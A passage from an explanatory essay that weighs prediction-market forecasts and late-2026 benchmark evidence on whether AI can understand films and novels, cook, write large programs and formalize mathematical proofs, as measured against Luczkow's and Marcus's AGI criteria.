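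Manifold's own figures also suggest that its forecasts are well calibrated. Its question pages carry the claim that forecasts are within four percentage points of the true probability on average. Manifold's *Calibration* reports a Brier score of 0.173 from a sample of 91,000 trades. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting YES as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Manifold also finds that calibration stops improving once a question has somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. Luczkow's five questions have far more, though many of their traders may have bet years ago and never come back. An independent comparison of four forecasting sites by wasabipesto likewise found prediction markets "pretty well calibrated".

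*Manifold Markets isn't very good*, however, argues that prices on the site lean towards YES, and that in an Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest they did worse than a simple average of predictions from the same number of people. It also cites Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold, but the scores come from different questions, and one site's may be easier. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* makes a fairer comparison, using 64 questions that appeared on both sites. Metaculus still did better, at 0.084 against 0.107.

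Expertium's *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026), a larger study, also found a lean towards YES. Prices were about eight points too high three days after a question opened, six points halfway through its life and one point just before it resolved. Luczkow's questions were roughly halfway through their lives in the spring of 2026. If the tasks are independent, taking six points off each of his prices still leaves an 87% chance of three or more successes and a 16% chance of all five.

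Expertium also measured skill, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always stating the share of similar questions that resolve YES. Halfway through their lives, 4,215 questions about AI scored 0.31. The score for 400 questions about mathematics was only 0.09, which gives less reason to trust the price on the proof task. These results need some caution because Expertium filtered the questions by their final number of traders and total lifespan, which nobody could have known when the early prices formed. Expertium accepted this criticism when a commenter raised it.

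Traders forecast the ruling as well as the technology, and a price doesn't separate the two. The 81% price on the novel question could combine a 95% chance that AI reads novels reliably with an 85% chance that Luczkow agrees. Calibration records can't separate them either, because they compare prices with how questions resolved. If every judge on a site were too lenient, the site would still look accurate as long as its traders expected the leniency.

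## How close AI is to each task in late 2026

Researchers can test these abilities without waiting for Luczkow's rulings. AI has come closest on proofs: one model formalized about 80% of a set of hard textbook proofs. AI has also rebuilt a program longer than the 10,000 lines in Marcus's coding task, although it had an existing program to imitate. The film tests described below left out the strongest models of late 2026, the evidence on novels is indirect, and the evidence on cooking comes from a simulator.

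### Films

In *Movie Facts and Fibs (MF2)*, Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025) tested models on 53 full-length films from 1920 to 1970. They preferred films with few online reviews because models were less likely to know those films from training. Annotators watched the films and wrote 868 pairs of statements about the stories, each with one true statement and a slightly altered false one. A model judges each statement separately and gets credit for a pair only if both answers are correct, so random guessing scores 25%.

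People who had watched the films and answered from memory scored 84.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 60.6% with pictures and subtitles. It scored 56.7% with the subtitles alone and only 37.2% with the pictures alone, so most of its performance came from the subtitles. It scored 43.7% with just the title and year, so it either had learned something about the films in training or could tell which statements sounded plausible. It received only 120 still frames per film, about one every 44 seconds, and a person would also miss a lot watching that way.

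Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test, with more than 6,300 questions about what the characters in 94 films believe and why. All the films are from 2023 or later. One question is how Logan's trust in Wade changes in *Deadpool & Wolverine*. The answer depends on a promise at minute 35, an admission at minute 61 and a refusal at minute 112. A language model checks each answer against a list of claims. The final score, F1, combines the share of required claims that the answer includes with the share of the answer's claims that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

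| What the model received | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Screenplay | 0.544 |
| Video and subtitles | 0.304 |
| Subtitles only | 0.175 |
| Silent video only | 0.099 |

The pictures mattered more in this test than in the older one. Adding them to the subtitles raised one model's score from 0.165 to 0.304. But that model still contradicted about one claim in six, which is too many for a task that requires saying "accurately" what is going on.

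Shaar and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are weaker than the best commercial ones. They had a language model write the questions and gave no human score for comparison. Two annotators who checked 150 questions agreed on keeping 83% of them.

Neither set of results would satisfy Luczkow's film question or Marcus's wording. The strongest current models might do much better. The useful test would be to show them a new film with its sound and compare their answers with ordinary viewers' answers.

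### Novels

The screenplay test is also the closest substitute for a test on novels, because the model reads a long story and answers questions that require inference. The best model's answers included only 51% of the required claims.

Another model scored 0.61 on questions about what a character wrongly believes and 0.33 on questions about the order in which a character learns a set of facts. Its lowest score, 0.20, was on questions about what one character thinks another believes about a third. The evidence for these usually lies within about five minutes of the film, so they are probably hard because of the nested reasoning rather than the length of the text.

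The screenplays in the test, however, average 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a quarter of the length of a 100,000-word novel. Novelists can state a character's thoughts outright, which makes some questions easier, but they can also use a narrator who misunderstands events, like Lockwood in *Wuthering Heights*. The model with the best screenplay score is fairly small, so its failures are weak evidence of what the leading models can do.

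Those models could probably meet Luczkow's criterion if he mostly asks about plot. To show that they do, someone would have to test them on several new novels alongside human readers and count the errors on questions that need inference.

Marcus's word "reliably" also rules out invented events. In September 2026, his first example of something smart people can usually do and machines still struggle with was not making things up. Luczkow, who hasn't set an error limit, might accept a model that answers 49 questions about a book correctly and invents a death in the fiftieth answer, but Marcus could reasonably say that the model hadn't read the book reliably.

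### Cooking

*CookBench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models in a simulated kitchen. The model follows a recipe by choosing from about 35 actions, such as picking something up, cutting or pouring, which the software carries out through keyboard and mouse commands. An average task takes about 120 steps, compared with about 12 in ALFRED, an older test of household tasks. Cai and colleagues judged that no existing system could complete a whole task alone, so they kept a person involved in the trials. Even so, the models had trouble with physical common sense and with keeping track of what they had already done.

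Models have improved since August 2025, but a perfect score in this simulator wouldn't show that a robot can cook. Picking up an egg takes one command in the simulation, but a robot has to find the egg and grip it firmly enough to lift it without crushing it. The simulated cook also gets a map of the kitchen that lists where objects are and how much they weigh, while a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to open the cupboards and look.

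Even a small failure rate per step can ruin many dishes when the recipe is long. Suppose a dish takes 120 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failed step ruins the dish. The robot would then finish only 30% of its dishes. To stay within the 1% failure limit in Barnett's Metaculus question, it could fail at only about one step in 12,000. Real robots can often try again after a mistake, so the actual requirement is less strict, but Barnett's time limit restricts how often they can retry.

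Luczkow's question and Marcus's wording both require actual cooking. The evidence would have to be a physical robot making full meals in unfamiliar kitchens, with all its failures reported. Simulated planning falls some way short of that, and the case for AI is weakest on this task.

### Code

*MirrorCode* tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without access to its source code or the internet. The rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. Epoch AI, a research group, developed *MirrorCode* with METR, which evaluates AI models.

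Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and the test they failed was for a rarely used command that edits dates.

Gotree is open source, so the model may have seen its code in training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorization and failed to rebuild others that did. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the models' success, though it may have helped.

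The more important difference from Marcus's task is that an existing program specifies what to build much more precisely than a prose description, because it settles every question about what the new version should do. A bakery owner who wants an ordering website may never have considered what happens when two customers buy the last cake at the same moment. The AI has to notice the gap and either ask her or make a sensible guess. MirrorCode doesn't test that skill, though it checks the result more strictly than she would, since she wouldn't compare 2,001 outputs with a reference copy.

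Luczkow's criterion also requires a comparison with human code, and MirrorCode has no human versions to count bugs in. A typical programmer's first attempt is unlikely to do much better than one failed test in 2,001. But gotree is a single success, and Epoch AI says that MirrorCode is not fully solved. The 16,000 lines are also the length of the original, and a rewrite can be shorter. To test Luczkow's criterion, AI and human programmers would need to build programs of at least 10,000 lines from prose descriptions, and testers would need to count the bugs without knowing who wrote each version. AI might well pass that test today, because he requires only typical projects.

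Marcus's version is further off. The failed date command is a bug, and "reliably" means that one good result isn't enough.

AI has made some progress even on the "bug-free" part, which Luczkow dropped as untestable. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. But such a proof needs an exact statement of what "correct" means. That statement is fairly easy to write for compression, where unpacking a file must give back the original, and much harder for a bakery website. As with gotree, the AI had an existing program to work from.

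### Proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, about 45% of them came with Lean code. The post also gives a count of 290 theorems with code, which would be 40% of the papers. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, came with code for one of its corollaries. That leaves about 250 papers, or 35%, whose code at least states the main result.

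These papers are weak evidence about Marcus's task, because a model that formalizes its own results can choose an argument that is easy to write in Lean and change it when the checker rejects a step. Anthropic describes Claude working this way, formalizing many of its new results while it was still looking for the proof. Someone else's published proof is fixed, including its gaps, and Luczkow's rule about faithful translation prevents the AI from switching to an easier argument.

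Mathematicians have formalized many existing papers with AI. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) lists seven projects that Armstrong and his collaborators finished within two or three weeks. One was his 145-page paper on diffusion, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean. He used $200 subscriptions to commercial models, with one AI agent directing up to a dozen others. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that more than a dozen people in Taylor's research community have verified their papers with AI. In February 2026 this was still difficult and the code was very poor, but by November he and two colleagues were publishing instructions for beginners.

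*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) offers prompts only for papers under 150 pages that rely on no outside results except those in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Mathlib covers most undergraduate mathematics but only selected research topics, and research papers usually rely on other papers. The mathematicians in these reports also chose which papers to formalize, often their own, and didn't report how many attempts failed. For one theorem, Armstrong had the AI compare several published proofs and pick the most convenient, which is sensible but wouldn't satisfy Luczkow.

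*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports the best success rate, on 341 tasks from 24 advanced textbooks and course notes. The model receives a theorem already stated in Lean and its proof in ordinary language. It must write the formal proof, including any definitions and intermediate results that Mathlib lacks. With a limit of $200 per task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, or 82%. Of the 341 tasks, 129 were solved by all nine models and 59 by none.

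The models depended heavily on being able to test their work. On 230 tasks with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, solved 163 when it could run Lean and revise its answer, but only 6 when it had to answer once without tools.

Astra's 82% is above Luczkow's 75%, but the two figures measure different things. Human experts wrote the formal statements in AutoformBench, while Luczkow wants the AI to write the statements too. The grading also accepts any valid proof of the statement, whether or not it follows the book. The tasks aren't a random sample of mathematics either, because Arnal and colleagues picked challenging proofs, which lowers the score, but picked only those for which Mathlib had enough related material for a model to make progress.

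Writing the statement still takes the most human work. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false, as Xena shows in two lines of code. Nobody could prove that version, but a mistake that weakens a theorem can go unnoticed. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, but a person would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that the statement is right. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a tool that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one possible reading, but Luczkow's rules don't allow those questions.

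Some very large projects have succeeded anyway. Anthropic reports that Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean with only occasional short instructions from a researcher. The formal statement of the theorem could be trusted because it matched the one already in Mathlib. Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, notes that the Stacks Project, a huge reference work on algebraic geometry, is now in Lean too.

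AI is therefore close to Luczkow's criterion and may already be able to meet it. Testing it on a random sample of recent arXiv papers, with experts checking the AI-written statements, would show whether it can. Marcus's "arbitrary proofs" is a stricter standard, and Astra doesn't meet it because it had 60 failures on AutoformBench. Such failures would also matter in Marcus's bet with Brundage, where an AI with an 82% success rate would succeed on all 20 papers about one time in fifty.

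### Marcus's view, and whether one system is enough

Marcus has recently judged AI against the Brundage list, which includes all the 2022 tasks except cooking. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* (August 2026), he called the model very impressive but said he would be surprised if it managed even five of the ten tasks. After the model's release, he added that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* includes the remark.

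He is right that nobody has shown a full success on his terms, but his remark doesn't distinguish tasks that AI has failed from tasks that nobody has properly tested. One forecast in his post also proved wrong within months, when Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ernest Davis, who helped write the original tasks, had told him that formalization did not seem close to being solved and that it was "quite safe to say" that no AI could formalize that proof.

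Marcus's explanation for the progress in mathematics is better supported. He argues that software can check proofs and code automatically, which gives AI companies unlimited practice material with known answers, and that most of life doesn't provide such material. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 163 solved tasks to 6 fits the first half of his argument. No program can check an interpretation of a novel the way software checks a proof. This is a good reason to expect slower progress on films, novels and cooking. The best models haven't been tested, though, so the weak film scores can't confirm it.

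The same evidence weakens an argument Marcus could make under his single-system condition, that formalizing proofs might need a specialized program. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic says the model that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem is too. One system could therefore plausibly attempt all four tasks that don't need a body. But the best results on films, code and proofs come from different models, so the tests above don't show any single model succeeding at three of the four.

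It is also unclear what counts as a single system. Armstrong's agents came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The cheaper models wrote most of the Lean, and stronger ones fixed their mistakes. The software around a model can matter as much as the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.
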